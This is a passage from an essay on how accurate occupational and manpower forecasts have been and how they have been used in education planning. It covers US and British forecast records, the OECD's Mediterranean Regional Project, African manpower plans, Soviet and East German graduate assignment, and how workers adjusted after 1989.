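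BLS beat the no-change rule by a small margin. The absolute differences between the forecast and actual shares of all 820 occupations add up to 19.6 percentage points for BLS and 21.1 for the rule. Each misplaced job counts twice in these sums, once in an occupation with too many jobs and once in an occupation with too few, so BLS put 9.8% of jobs in the wrong occupation and the rule put 10.6% there. With its industry forecasts and changing occupational coefficients, BLS correctly placed less than one more job in a hundred than the rule did.

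BLS forecasts beat the rule most clearly for office staff, production workers and healthcare practitioners. They did worse than the rule for healthcare support workers, such as nursing assistants, and for transport and material moving workers.

Unlike the no-change rule, extending the trend would let a growing occupation's share keep growing. BLS compares its forecasts with a trend for industries, but not for occupations. Its *Industry Projections Evaluation* uses a straight line fitted to employment in the ten years before the forecast. BLS underestimated the total number of jobs in 2024 by 6.0%, while the trend line was 13.0% too low. BLS was also closer in 12 of 16 sectors, the exceptions being utilities, private education, leisure and hospitality, and the federal government.

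The straight line was a weak benchmark, though, because the ten years before 2014 included the Great Recession. In construction, it projected 3.5 million jobs in 2024, while BLS forecast 6.9 million and the actual figure was 8.2 million. Much of BLS's advantage in such sectors probably came from assuming that the economy would recover. In health care and social assistance, the straight line was almost as accurate, with an error of 3.6% compared with 3.0% for BLS.

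These industry errors carry over into the occupational forecasts. BLS forecast 4.8 million jobs in transport and warehousing, but there were 6.7 million. It forecast 924,000 jobs in mining, but there were 586,000. Even a perfect estimate of the occupational mix could not have made up for errors this large.

Students choosing between occupations need to know which will grow faster, and older US forecasts predicted this poorly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) found that its forecast for 2008–18 had correctly picked which occupations would grow faster than the economy only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Another BLS forecast thrown off by the 2007–09 recession was right 57% of the time.

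Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) often gets the direction of change right but has underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The largest errors involved new technology. BLS expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23%, but it grew by 553%. BLS expected employment in retail sales to be stable, but it fell after 2014.

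### British forecasts and the limits of detail

The main British forecasters, at the University of Warwick, give rules of thumb for their own accuracy. They say they typically forecast employment in an occupation to within 7% over five to ten years and predict the direction of change correctly in about 80% of cases (Wilson, 2024, *The Skills Imperative 2035*). These figures are for about 25 broad occupational groups, so they are consistent with Hughes's results for broad groups elsewhere. The same figures appear in *Working Futures 2017-2027* (Wilson, May-Gillings and colleagues, 2020), so they are not from a new evaluation.

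The forecasters usually come within 10% of an industry's actual employment, and they get the direction of change right about 90% of the time. But their errors in yearly growth rates are about as large as the growth rates themselves. An industry forecast to grow by 1% a year could easily not grow at all or grow by 2%.

Wilson attributes much of the error to later revisions of the data. In July 2022 the UK's Office for National Statistics announced that it had miscoded occupations in its 2021 labour force survey. It published corrected data a year later, and the Warwick team had to revise its forecasts to 2035. If statisticians are unsure how many people work in an occupation today, the forecast starts with an error.

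The British system also shows that users want more detail than the data can support. The forecasters produce about 810,000 separate series, divided by industry, occupation, region, sex, employment status and qualification. Yet Wilson advises users not to report any figure that covers fewer than 10,000 people, and considers figures below 1,000 probably too uncertain to be useful. The region with 1,000 electricians in the first section would be at that lower limit, so a local college deciding how many electricians to train would be relying on the kind of figure the forecasters consider least reliable.

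### What the comparisons cannot show

Evaluators can compare a forecast with the outcome only if the statistics still include the occupation. The Census Bureau changed its classification after BLS made its forecast for 1960–75, and only 76 of the 162 occupations remained similar enough to check. The evaluation for 2004–14 left out 81 of 840 occupations.

The missing occupations are often those that have changed, because statisticians revise their lists partly to include new kinds of work. These are probably the hardest to forecast, so leaving them out makes the record look better. For 2014–24, BLS converted the old categories into the new ones to include every occupation. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* explains that this meant combining some occupations and dividing others according to their past employment, which introduces errors of its own. BLS did not evaluate its 2010–20 forecast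 because the pandemic had distorted the 2020 data.

Employers can also change the number of workers counted in an occupation by changing job titles. Hughes cites an OECD description of "grading creep", in which employers regrade workers from low-skill occupations into higher-skill ones. A forecast of more skilled jobs then looks correct even if the work is the same.

A forecast may also change what happens, as in the Canadian case, where a projected shortage prompts more training. Wilson argues that because forecasters often want to influence behaviour, "forecasting accuracy is in this sense a chimera". The effect can make forecasts look more accurate than they were, as well as less. If colleges train 1,000 extra technicians because of a forecast, and employers hire them for work that less qualified people used to do, the next census will seem to confirm that employers needed 1,000 more technicians.

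Even a perfect forecast of employment would not show whether there will be a shortage of workers, because employment statistics count only people who have jobs. Suppose hospitals want 11,500 nurses but can find only 10,000. A forecast of 10,000 would count as perfect without giving any warning of the shortage, while one that correctly predicted how many nurses hospitals wanted would count as 15% too high.

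To forecast a shortage, a planner also has to forecast supply, and the errors in the two forecasts can add up. In the engineer example, demand is 9,300 and supply is 8,300. If each figure could be wrong by 7% in either direction, the result could range from a shortage of about 2,230 engineers to a surplus of about 230. A ministry could not use these forecasts to decide whether to open or close places, even though each one meets the usual standard of accuracy.

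Many forecasters therefore avoid the calculation. Wilson and colleagues do not project the supply of workers to each occupation, because people with very different qualifications do the same job and the boundaries are too blurred to model. The Dutch forecaster ROA does project how many people will finish each type of course, but it warned that its forecasts could not be read as shortages and surpluses (ROA, 2021).

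Counts of jobs also miss changes in the work itself. Pullen (2024), in *Future skills projections and analysis*, reviewed more than 70 skills forecasts for the UK's Department for Education and found that few tried to show how the skills within an occupation would change.

### Whether a rough direction is enough

Forecasters reply that critics are judging them by a purpose they gave up long ago. Wilson (2001), in *Forecasting skill requirements at national and company levels*, argues that some forecasting is unavoidable, because a college that keeps its courses unchanged is implicitly predicting that nothing will change. On this view, it is better to state the assumptions openly so that others can check them. Hughes compares occupational forecasters with early weather forecasters, who could not yet predict when rain would start and stop, but whose general descriptions still helped people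 decide whether to take an umbrella.

In Ireland, SOLAS's *Summer Skills Bulletin* presents forecasts from Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, as guidance on the "potential direction of change" for education and training. In the Netherlands, ROA's *Project Onderwijs-Arbeidsmarkt (POA)* cites growing evidence that people make better choices of course and occupation when they have more information about the labour market.

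The reply is convincing for large, slow changes. BLS correctly expected health care to keep growing strongly, and its forecast for office work was closer than the no-change rule's. Such forecasts can help a student choose between broad fields, but they are much less useful for choosing between two particular occupations. A forecast that both will grow is usually correct but doesn't help the student choose, and BLS's record of 52% and 57% gives little reason to trust a forecast of which will grow faster.

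ROA (2025) also does not support governments that want to use the forecasts to limit student places. There were renewed calls in The Hague, the seat of the Dutch government, in December 2025 to limit student numbers in courses where supply exceeded demand, and ROA answered that this was the wrong policy.

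## What happened when market and newly independent economies planned by forecast

In the 1960s, governments used forecasts to set student numbers, usually with the aim of increasing them. The largest international attempt was the Mediterranean Regional Project. The OECD and the governments of Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain, Turkey and Yugoslavia worked out how much schooling each country would need between 1960 and 1975 to reach its economic growth target.

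Lemos (2014), in *A OCDE e a mudança de paradigma nas políticas públicas de educação*, traces the project to a request from Portugal. In 1959 the country required only four years of school for boys and three for girls. The education minister, Francisco Leite Pinto, wanted to spend far more but knew the Salazar dictatorship would refuse. He therefore proposed a forecasting study, which would also help him argue for the money. Portuguese specialists would do the work, while the OECD advised them and shared the cost. The OECD wanted more influence over education policy, so it extended the project to five other countries with low incomes, large farm workforces and few qualified workers.

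Economists already had a reason to give governments this job. Past & Present's *Development and education* quotes the development economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, who pointed out that a firm that trains a worker loses its investment if the worker leaves for another firm. Training was therefore a poor investment for the firm but an excellent one for the state. This is a good reason to spend public money on training, but it doesn't show that a ministry can calculate how many people to train.

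### How the project worked

Hughes notes that the OECD signed a separate agreement with each government. Each government appointed a team of five or six people, including economists, statisticians and education specialists. The OECD supplied consultants and brought the team directors together to compare methods.

The OECD expected the teams to use Parnes's 1962 adaptation of the manpower requirements approach to estimate what education the workforce of 1975 would need. Each team could then compare this estimate with what the schools were likely to produce, and work out how many pupils, teachers and classrooms its country needed and what they would cost.

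Planners had less than fifteen years to act. An engineer starting work in 1975 had to begin a five-year degree in 1970, and a seven-year secondary course in 1963. Portugal presented its report to the public in April 1964. By then, any extra engineers for 1975 had to come from children already in secondary school.

### Why Portugal's own team rejected the method

The Portuguese team decided it could not use the OECD's method because technology would change too much in fifteen years to know what mix of occupations an industry would need. Nor could it copy the mix from a richer country, because countries defined occupations differently and their qualifications differed in length and content. The team also found that Portuguese statistics were incomplete and sometimes inconsistent.

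Any recommendation for intermediate technicians would have depended heavily on which country the team copied. By the team's own figures, Portugal had two intermediate technicians for every three senior ones, while industrial countries had between three and six for every senior one. For every 1,000 senior technicians, Portugal had about 670 intermediate ones, but a planner who copied an industrial country could have recommended anything from 3,000 to 6,000.

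The team began instead with the education of the 1960 workforce and assumed that it would improve. About a fifth of Portuguese workers were illiterate, and another two-thirds had left primary school without a certificate. The team assumed that compulsory schooling would rise to six years from 1965, that illiteracy would disappear by 1975, and that fewer pupils would fail or drop out. It then calculated how many pupils and graduates this would mean and compared the numbers with those for the previous fifteen years.

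| Level of education | Average yearly enrolment, 1960–75 (multiple of 1945–60) | People completing it, 1960–75 (multiple of 1945–60) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| First stage of secondary | 11.2 | 6.6 |
| Later stages of secondary | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Primary teacher training | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Intermediate technical | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Higher education | 2.5 | 2.3 |

These figures described a school system that the team thought Portugal ought to have. Although they appeared in a manpower project, the team had not derived them from the needs of industry.

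The plan relied heavily on schools becoming more efficient. The team expected the number of children finishing primary school to double while enrolment rose by only 11%. But almost a quarter of primary pupils were repeating a year in 1961/62. Of every 100 children in the fourth year of primary school in 1950/51, 18 went on to secondary school, five finished it and two earned a degree.

In July 1964, three months after the report came out, the government extended compulsory schooling from four years to six. The change applied only to children starting school that year, so it kept nobody in school longer until 1968. In 1965 the education ministry set up a planning office. By then Inocêncio Galvão Teles had replaced Leite Pinto as minister. He refused to adopt the report as a plan, on the grounds that education had higher purposes than production.

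In 1968 the team's leader, Alves Martins, compared the results with the projections. Total enrolment in Portugal was about 30,000 above the minimum the team had set. But enrolment was too low in the first stage of secondary school, intermediate technical courses, teacher training, and university science and technology, so the country was falling behind in the technical subjects that had motivated the project. The number of people completing their courses was below the minimum at every level.

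Historians disagree about how much the project changed. António Teodoro called it an almost academic exercise with very little direct influence on reform, but thought it helped turn Portuguese policy towards expansion by bringing officials into contact with the OECD. Lemos gives it more credit, mainly for the two extra years of compulsory schooling. Sacuntala de Miranda accepted that OECD pressure led to those extra years, but added that the government introduced them before it had enough teachers and schools.

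### How much the assumptions mattered

Robinson Hollister, an American economist, evaluated the project's methods for the OECD in 1967. He acknowledged the disagreements over method but still considered educational planning necessary. It was hard to make the numbers precise enough to act on, because the planners had to assume both how productive workers would become and how much education their jobs would require.

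An imaginary industry has 100,000 technicians, 40,000 of whom have studied beyond secondary school. Its output will grow 6% a year for fifteen years, and technicians will remain the same share of its workers. If productivity grows 5% a year and half the technicians will need education beyond secondary school, the industry must add about 18,000 people with that education, before counting retirements. If productivity grows 4% a year and 60% of technicians will need it, the industry must add about 40,000.

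A planner in 1960 could have defended either pair of assumptions, yet the second requires more than twice as many extra graduates. Both assumptions contribute to the difference. Lowering only productivity growth, to 4%, raises the figure from 18,000 to 27,000, and raising only the education share, to 60%, raises it to 29,000.

In 1976 the OECD conceded that planning based on manpower estimates had failed, at least as governments had applied it. According to Lemos, the OECD gave the same reasons the Portuguese team had given for rejecting the method.

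### Spain missed its targets and grew anyway

Spain's government was more enthusiastic about the project because the officials who ran economic policy wanted foreign support for reform. *International Organizations and Educational Change in Spain during the 1960s* (Delgado Gómez-Escalonilla, 2020) describes a wide gap between what the project recommended and what Spain did.

The project's experts wanted Spain to raise spending on education from 1.8% of national output in 1961 to 4% in 1975. This meant increasing spending by nearly 13% a year, from about 14 billion pesetas in 1962 to 66 billion in 1975. The government raised the school-leaving age to 14 and opened technical schools, but it spent less than its own forecasts, which were lower than the project's proposal. Secondary enrolment rose from 12.7% of the age group to 30.9% during the 1960s. To reach the project's goal of 50% by 1975,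 enrolment would have had to rise about twice as fast in the remaining years.

Spain's economy nevertheless grew about 7% a year through the 1960s. It relied on foreign technology, obtained through foreign investment and licensing, instead of training enough people to develop its own. This is hard to reconcile with Parnes's idea of requirements as the workers a country must have to reach its targets. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because many of the missing secondary pupils would not have started work until the 1970s. Spain might also have grown faster, or depended less on foreign firms, with a better-educated workforce.

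### What the comparative reviews found

Like Spain and Portugal, other countries found that forecasts were a poor basis for detailed plans. In 1973 Bashir Ahamad and Mark Blaug published an evaluation of ten forecasting studies from Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Thailand, Nigeria, India and Sweden. The case studies examined how forecasters had made their estimates and how the estimates had turned out. They gave little support to the idea that a ministry in either a rich or a poor country could match graduates to jobs.

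Richard Jolly and Christopher Colclough reviewed African manpower plans in 1972, and Jolly returned to the subject in *African Manpower Plans* (1975). In the 1972 review, they found that planners had concentrated on what they could easily count, mainly the output of schools and universities. Planners had paid much less attention to training at work and informal education, although people also acquired skills in these ways.

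Planners kept using the method despite these criticisms. *Forecasting skilled-manpower needs* (Youdi and Hinchliffe, 1985) brought together the experience of eleven countries, including France, West Germany and the United Kingdom. Youdi found that the manpower requirements approach was still dominant, and that one of its most crucial assumptions was that there is little or no substitution between kinds of worker.

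These reviews are good evidence that the forecasts were not accurate enough for detailed planning. They don't show whether countries would have done better without forecasts, because the reviewers studied countries that had made them.

### From shortage to surplus in Africa

African governments had a more urgent reason to forecast than the Mediterranean countries. When colonial rule ended, foreigners held most senior and professional posts. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Manpower planning* (1965) explains that almost all the African plans of the early 1960s arose from this acute shortage of qualified citizens. Governments wanted to expand the school systems that colonial administrations had designed and to fill senior posts with their own citizens.

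Most of the plans covered "high-level manpower", usually people in jobs that required a degree. In many countries the shortage was worse among people with a secondary education. Governments often expected the shortage of graduates to come later, when foreigners left and the economy grew.

*The requirements and supply of high level manpower*, a forecast for Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia), shows how planners made such an estimate with little data. They counted the country's high-level workers in 1961 and compared past growth in their number with the growth of the economy. They then estimated how fast the economy would grow, allowed for replacements, and compared the total number of workers needed with the number of Africans who would finish their education at home or overseas.

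Replacing foreigners creates a large demand for graduates, but only once. Suppose a new country has 1,000 senior posts, of which foreigners hold 900. It wants its own citizens in all of them within ten years, while the number of posts grows 5% a year. By the end there will be 1,629 posts, so the country needs about 1,530 more qualified citizens, or 153 a year. In the eleventh year it needs little more than 81, because the number of posts grows by 81 and most of the new officials are still too young to retire.

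If the universities go on producing 153 graduates a year, nearly half of them will find no senior post, even if the economy has grown as planned. If growth in posts slows to 2%, there will be only 33 new ones. A ten-year forecast could therefore predict the shortage correctly and still leave a country with universities that are too large in year eleven.

Nigeria went from a shortage of graduates to a surplus of school-leavers. As the country approached independence in 1960, a commission under the British educator Eric Ashby studied its need for higher education. The American economist Frederick Harbison estimated how many highly qualified workers Nigeria would need by 1970. The commission recommended a large expansion of universities and of the schools that supplied them.

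By then another expansion was already under way in Nigeria, where the government of the Western Region had introduced free primary education in 1955. Children who started the six-year primary course that year finished at the end of 1960, and many wanted paid jobs that the towns did not have. At about that time, the economist Archibald Callaway began research at the University of Ibadan on unemployed school-leavers.

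Harbison's forecast could not have caused that unemployment, because nobody had yet gone through the education it recommended. It also dealt with a different group from the unemployed. A country can be short of engineers while having too many primary school-leavers, and more university places do little for a sixteen-year-old who left school at twelve. The foreword to Callaway (1971), a study of educational planning and unemployed youth, attributes educated unemployment to "something more complex than a mistake in arithmetic". It points to families' strong demand for schooling, which persisted even when employers had little use for what pupils had learned.

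### Why the plans did not prevent unemployment

The growth target was an obvious source of error. Jolly and Colclough considered economic growth the most important variable in a manpower forecast, and governments had political reasons to choose an optimistic figure. If output grew more slowly than planned, employers would have fewer jobs for the people schools had trained. By the mid-1960s some countries had manpower plans but no serious plan for the rest of the economy, so they had little basis for their growth figures.

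Poor data made the error harder to notice, and more elaborate arithmetic could make an estimate look more reliable without improving it. In Ethiopia, the labour department produced a more mathematical forecast than an earlier one by foreign advisers. A reviewer complained that it did not warn readers about the risks of using such methods on extremely crude data.

The plans also left out most of the people who needed work. Tanzania's survey for its 1964–69 development plan covered high-level manpower, but most Tanzanians were subsistence farmers. Helping them become more productive was as much a matter of skills as training engineers was, but a count of degrees did not include those skills. Similarly, a planner who ignored apprenticeships and learning at work could overestimate how many people needed to learn a trade at school.

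Public pay scales would have caused problems even if the forecasts had been accurate. In newly independent African countries, the government provided about half of all paid jobs and employed perhaps three-quarters or more of the people in graduate posts. If its pay scales rewarded degrees and did not adjust when graduates became plentiful, students had little reason to stop seeking degrees. Suppose a graduate post pays five times as much as a school-leaver's job. A student with an even chance of getting a graduate post, and no job otherwise, can still expect two and a half times a school-leaver's pay on average. More students will enrol, and families will press the government for more places.

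A forecaster could not have fixed this by changing the occupational coefficients. The government would have had to change how it paid its own staff or how it charged for higher education. Graduate unemployment was partly the result of a wage that did not fall, and the manpower requirements approach did not include wages.

Finally, governments often did not carry out the plans. Spain underspent, and Portugal missed the technical enrolment targets that mattered most to the project. A plan may have been wrong, but it did not cause a surplus of graduates if the government never trained the extra graduates it called for. For the same reason, planners can claim less credit for good outcomes.

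### Would unemployment have been lower without forecasts?

In 1991 George Psacharopoulos, a World Bank economist who became one of the best-known critics of manpower forecasting, wrote that unemployment among school-leavers had grown worse despite decades of planning. He added that it "might have been lower" if nobody had ever tried the method.

The first part of this argument has some support. The World Bank's *Education* (1974) described millions of educated people without work while millions of jobs went unfilled because employers could not find people with the right skills. It attributed this mismatch to education having expanded in the wrong direction. Manpower plans were meant to prevent such a mismatch and had not done so.

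It is much harder to show that the forecasts made unemployment worse. Ideally, one would compare countries that forecast their manpower needs with similar countries that expanded their schools without forecasts, but nobody has such a comparison group. Governments turned to planning when they already had shortages, fast-growing populations and strong public demand for schools, which could have led to unemployment later with or without a forecast. For example, Nigeria's Western Region had made primary school free before the national manpower forecast existed.

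Experience in richer countries also suggests that families' demand for schooling would have driven much of the expansion anyway. At a 1961 conference in Washington, the OECD estimated that enrolment in its member countries would grow in a decade by 94% among people aged 15 to 19 and by 83% among those aged 20 to 24. Lemos reports that these figures seemed almost impossible to reach at the time, but growth exceeded them.

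Psacharopoulos could reply that forecasts made the expansion easier to justify. A minister who wanted more schools could call them an economic necessity, and in Portugal this helped extend compulsory education before the teachers were ready. But the extension also gave children two more years of schooling in a country where most workers had never finished primary school. Even if some of those children later had trouble finding work, it would be odd to count their extra schooling only as a planning error.

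His claim is therefore possible but unproven. It is most plausible where a government acted on a detailed forecast, paid for the extra places and then had no jobs for the graduates. It is least plausible for primary schooling, which governments had many other reasons to expand.

In a 1981 study of Indonesia's energy industry, Psacharopoulos himself had thought the method could help with narrow technical specialties where other workers could not easily fill the jobs. Accountants were different because, in a market economy, the planner could choose how many to train but not where they would work. Those Indonesia trained for the energy industry might take jobs elsewhere, and energy firms could hire accountants from other industries or retrain their own staff.

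## What happened in centrally planned economies

Soviet planners could decide both how many people to train and where they worked. They set the output of each industry, fixed how many students could enter each specialty, and sent most full-time graduates to a first job. If an output target required 9,300 engineers, the state could train that many, fund a post for each and fill the posts.

The Soviet record is harder to judge because the state created the posts that engineers filled. The planned and actual numbers of engineers would therefore tend to agree even if half the engineers had nothing useful to do. More useful questions are whether graduates stayed where the state sent them, whether employers used their training, and how they fared once the state stopped finding them jobs.

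### From a factory's request to a graduate's first job

Each enterprise worked out how many specialists it would need to meet its output targets and sent a request to the ministry that ran its industry. The ministries added up the requests. Gosplan, the state planning committee, compared the totals with the output plan and the colleges' teaching capacity. The planners then set a quota of students for each specialty. Engineers took about five years to train, so their quota had to match vacancies about five years later.

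A separate round of planning began as students approached graduation. Gateway to Russia's *How Soviet people got a job* describes commissions that placed graduates according to applications from ministries and enterprises. Philip Grossman, a US Central Intelligence Agency analyst who worked largely from Soviet decrees and statistics, sets out the rules in detail in *The National Politics of Labor Policy* (1977).

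The rules covered "specialists", meaning people who had studied at a university, an institute or a tekhnikum (a secondary technical college). The Soviet republics drew up a distribution plan for them, which planners in Moscow approved. Each college then had its own plan, listing the enterprises that were to receive its graduates. A commission chaired by the college's director matched students to these posts. It included members from the relevant ministry, the Communist Party and the party's youth league, and had to finish at least four months before graduation.

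A 1968 decree required graduates to stay in their assigned jobs for three years. Managers could not dismiss them without permission from a higher authority, and could not hire a recent graduate who had no papers for the job.

Most other workers found jobs for themselves. From 1940 the Soviet government drafted teenagers into vocational schools and then held them in compulsory jobs for four years, but it gave up most of this compulsion in the 1950s. In 1974, 86% of newly hired industrial workers in the Russian republic had found work without official help. Planners influenced these workers through pay, setting higher wages in heavy industry and remote regions. The Soviet Union therefore relied on wages to distribute most of its workers and assigned jobs mainly to scarce specialists.

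### Why factories asked for too many people

Suppose a ministry expects managers to exaggerate and cuts every request for engineers by a quarter. A factory that needs 12 engineers and asks for 12 will get 9. If it asks for 16, it will get the 12 it needs. Once every manager learns this, the ministry can no longer tell how many engineers the factories need, and colleges may train people to fill inflated requests.

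A western employer can exaggerate in a survey too, but it has to use its own revenue to pay the people it hires. A Soviet enterprise got its wage budget with its plan, and the state rarely let it close for losing money. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Managers also had reasons to keep more workers than current production needed, which economists call labour hoarding. Supplies often arrived late, so the factory had to rush to meet its target at the end of the month, and local officials might demand people for the harvest.

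Soviet officials knew about the problem. Grossman cites a Gosplan official who proposed in January 1977 that local job bureaus check whether employers needed the workers they requested. Ten years earlier, the government had begun an experiment that let the Shchekino chemical works keep part of the wages it saved by cutting staff. The works cut hundreds of jobs while its output rose, which suggests that it had been employing far more people than it needed.

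### What happened to assigned graduates

The number of specialists nearly tripled in twenty years, but the state assigned a smaller share of them.

| Soviet specialists graduating | 1955 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and institutes | 246,000 | 714,000 |
| Tekhnikums | 388,000 | 1,157,000 |
| Total | 634,000 | 1,871,000 |
| Share subject to compulsory assignment | 83% | 63% |

The share fell because more people were studying in the evening or by correspondence, and they did not have to accept an assignment. In 1975 the commissions also let about 15% of full-time graduates find their own jobs. By these figures, the state chose the first job of about 54% of that year's specialists, or roughly a million people.

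In practice, students had some say. Norio Horie, of the University of Toyama, reconstructed the process from teachers' recollections and the colleges' paperwork. Students chose with their tutors from a short list of employers, and often already knew the enterprise from an internship. Recollections from decades later are not strong evidence, but these fit the rules, which left colleges to match individual students with employers.

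The three-year rule made mistakes hard to correct. Before 1972, it barred managers from moving a badly placed graduate even to another job in the same plant. The government then introduced a one-year probationary period, apparently so that a bad match would last no longer than that.

Belarus still assigns graduates to jobs. *They don't ask you. They assign you* (2026), a policy report critical of the practice, says the state placed 98,000 people in 2024. In the Brest region, 42.5% of graduates did not keep their first assigned job, even though anyone who refuses an assignment owes compensation of 6 to 12 months' salary. Soviet graduates may have been more likely to stay, because they had almost no private employers to go to.

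Assignment helped young people get a first contract. Petrova and Sitnikova (2025), in *Nostalgia, self-determination, and freedom of choice*, asked Russians about the old system and found that respondents saw this help as a significant benefit. But they also wanted flexible hours and were ready to change jobs often, which a three-year posting rules out.

### Full employment and what it cost

The growth in technical education was a success, and low unemployment was too, with some qualification. The official unemployment figure of zero dates from 1930, when the Soviet government declared unemployment abolished, closed the labour exchanges and stopped paying benefits. It began reopening exchanges in 1969. In 1974, exchanges in the Russian republic registered nearly 1.2 million jobseekers and found work for 64% of them. The republic had about half of the Soviet Union's 135 million workers, so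 the number of jobseekers was relatively small and open unemployment was probably low.

The state could order enterprises to hire people. In 1966 it abolished the eleventh year of general school, so two classes left at once. That year 2.6 million pupils left school, up from 0.9 million the year before, and higher education had only 427,000 full-time places. The government told enterprises to hire young people equal to between 0.5% and 10% of their payroll. This kept many teenagers out of unemployment, but the number of jobs depended on how many pupils had left school, not on how much work there was.

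The American economist David Granick (1979) identified three drawbacks of job security in the Soviet Union: weak incentives to be productive, factories that made the wrong mix of goods within each broad category, and a large second economy of private trade outside the plan. In his 1987 book *Job Rights in the Soviet Union*, he argued that Soviet workers had in effect a right to keep their existing jobs, which is much more demanding than a right to some job. If a factory bought a machine that did the work of fifty people, it still had to find something for them to do.

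By the 1980s the Soviet government itself doubted that its colleges could produce people who would cope with such changes. A white paper by MEXT, Japan's education ministry, describes the reform guidelines that Mikhail Gorbachev's administration issued in March 1987. The problems behind them included overloaded courses and colleges that had little contact with workplaces. The state had spent half a century planning colleges around the needs of workplaces, but tying the number of students to industry's requests had not made the teaching useful to industry.

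### How East Germany limited university places

East Germany at first expanded its universities, partly because so many graduates were leaving. West Germany's census of June 1961 counted 97,200 graduates who had come from the East, including 13,000 medical graduates and 16,400 primary school teachers (Köhler 1995, *Qualifikationsstruktur und Hochschulentwicklung in der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik und der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*). A state can assign graduates to jobs only if they can't leave, and East Germany began building the Berlin Wall two months after the census.

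After 1971 the East German government reversed course and tied university places strictly to the estimated need for graduates. German History in Documents and Images' *Development of Higher Education in East and West Germany (1960–1990)* reports that East Germany admitted 43,975 first-year students in 1970 and only 31,531 in 1989, while West German universities admitted 86,649 in 1970 and 179,186 in 1990. East German planners also let fewer pupils take the Abitur, the school-leaving exam for university entrance, and the share of young people who passed it fell from 17–18% to 12%.

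Officials justified the limit by arguing that the country had reached a suitable mix of qualifications, which would stay much the same for the foreseeable future. East Germany thus adopted as policy the fixed coefficients that Western forecasters had assumed to make their calculations possible. In West Germany, where student numbers followed demand from families, private firms responded by hiring more graduates, and Köhler reports that fears of a growing class of unemployable graduates proved groundless. The two economies, which had been one country until the 1940s, came to use different proportions of graduates partly because they had trained different proportions.

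The East German system was efficient at producing graduates. In the mid-1980s it had about a tenth as many students as West Germany, but five years later it produced three-tenths as many graduates. Courses were short and closely supervised, and few students dropped out or changed subject.

The system achieved this efficiency by restricting students' freedom to choose. They applied for a particular subject and could rarely change it later. Some waited so long for a place that they gave up, while men who signed up for three years in the army could get into popular courses sooner. Even so, places in unpopular subjects stayed empty, and in the 1980s planners had to let slightly more pupils take the Abitur than there were university places.

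Planners also found it so hard to balance the numbers of graduates and jobs in narrow categories that they began counting university and technical college graduates together. This made the totals easier to balance, but it encouraged employers to put university graduates in technicians' jobs. The government sometimes improved the figures without training anyone. In 1957 it reclassified 111 unskilled and semi-skilled jobs as skilled, and from 1974 workers could obtain skilled status through experience alone.

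The limits seem to have favoured families who already had degrees. In 1989, 47% of East German students had a graduate father, although only about 11% of men in the fathers' generation had degrees. In West Germany, 27% of new students had a graduate father. Köhler suggests that strict selection for scarce places helped educated parents pass on their advantage. This was a serious failure for a state that had set out to open universities to workers' children, and comparing planned and actual graduate numbers would not have revealed it.

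### How China ended job assignment

China adopted the Soviet approach in the 1950s and assigned its university graduates to jobs. The Communist Party began to loosen the system in 1985, when it let universities admit some students outside the state plan, sponsored by an employer or at their own expense. A 1993 reform programme set a goal of having most graduates find their own jobs. Universities began charging nearly all students fees in the late 1990s, and by about 2000 the state had largely stopped assigning graduates.

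In China, fees and freedom of job choice arrived together because job assignment had been a kind of bargain, in which graduates owed the state work in return for a publicly funded education. Once students were paying for their own education, the state had a weaker claim on their work. Such arrangements were not unique to communist states. CISRus' *Mandatory Post-Graduate Work Contracts* (2025) notes that students educated at public expense in nineteenth-century Prussia also had to serve the state for several years.

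China stopped assigning graduates to jobs but kept control of university admissions, and in 1999 it raised the intake by nearly half. Its economy was growing by around 10% a year when it ended job assignment, so graduates who lost a guaranteed post had much better prospects of finding work than graduates in eastern Europe.

### What the training was worth after 1989

When the communist governments fell, workers the state had trained for particular industries had to find work in economies where people no longer wanted many of those industries' products. Campos and Dabušinskas (2008), in *So Many Rocket Scientists, So Few Marketing Clerks*, argue that the planned economies had educated people to a high level but for the wrong occupations. They studied how workers in Estonia adjusted, using a 1995 survey of 9,608 people drawn at random from the 1989 census. The survey asked about each person's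 work since 1989, so it follows the same people from the planned economy into the market.

Of the people employed at both the start and end of the period, 35% had moved to a different broad occupational group and 47% had changed their detailed occupation. Nearly seven in ten of the changes also involved a new firm and a new industry. Similar studies found that about 30% of Russian workers changed occupation between 1991 and 1995, and about 35% of Hungarian workers did so between 1989 and 1995.

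Much of the movement between occupations in Estonia may have been what any market economy would produce. In the American data that Freeman used, nearly a third of workers changed their detailed occupation in five years of the 1960s, without any economic collapse. The comparison is rough because the two countries classify occupations differently.

Campos and Dabušinskas found that about as many people had moved to occupations requiring more schooling as to occupations requiring less, but most had moved to lower-paying ones. This is consistent with people losing the value of skills specific to their old occupations. But Soviet planners had deliberately set higher wages in heavy industry, so some of these workers may have lost that advantage rather than the value of their skills.

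The survey also shows how quickly people began to respond to pay. In 1990, when Estonia was still a Soviet republic, workers were no more likely to leave their occupation if other occupations paid better, and if anything they were less likely to. Estonia introduced most of its market reforms in 1992 and 1993, and by 1994 workers were more likely to leave for better pay, as economists would expect. If pay in other occupations was higher by one standard deviation (a typical difference between workers), the chance of switching that year rose by 2 percentage points.

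None of this isolates the effect of narrow training. Employment in Estonia fell by 22% between 1989 and 1995, partly because many ethnic Russians emigrated. By 1994 farming and fishing had lost 44% of their workers and manufacturing nearly 28%, while employment in finance had doubled. A broadly educated machinist would also have lost his job when the factory closed. The government also pushed people to move by setting unemployment benefits at about 10% of wages and stopping them after six months. The switching rates leave out people who had no job in 1995, whose skills may have been the hardest to use elsewhere.

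Campos and Dabušinskas tried to measure how easily each person's qualifications transferred to other occupations. Their index ranked basic education as the most transferable and theology as the least. It did not consistently predict who changed occupation, perhaps only because it measured transferability poorly.

A Romanian school reform helps separate the effects of narrow training from those of the collapse in output. In 1973 the government moved many pupils from vocational training into general education without changing the average length of schooling. In *General Education versus Vocational Training* (2010), Ofer Malamud and Cristian Pop-Eleches compared men born just too early for the reform with men born just late enough. Both groups were in their thirties when communism fell, so they looked for work in the same shrinking economy, but the younger men were more likely to have had a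 general education.

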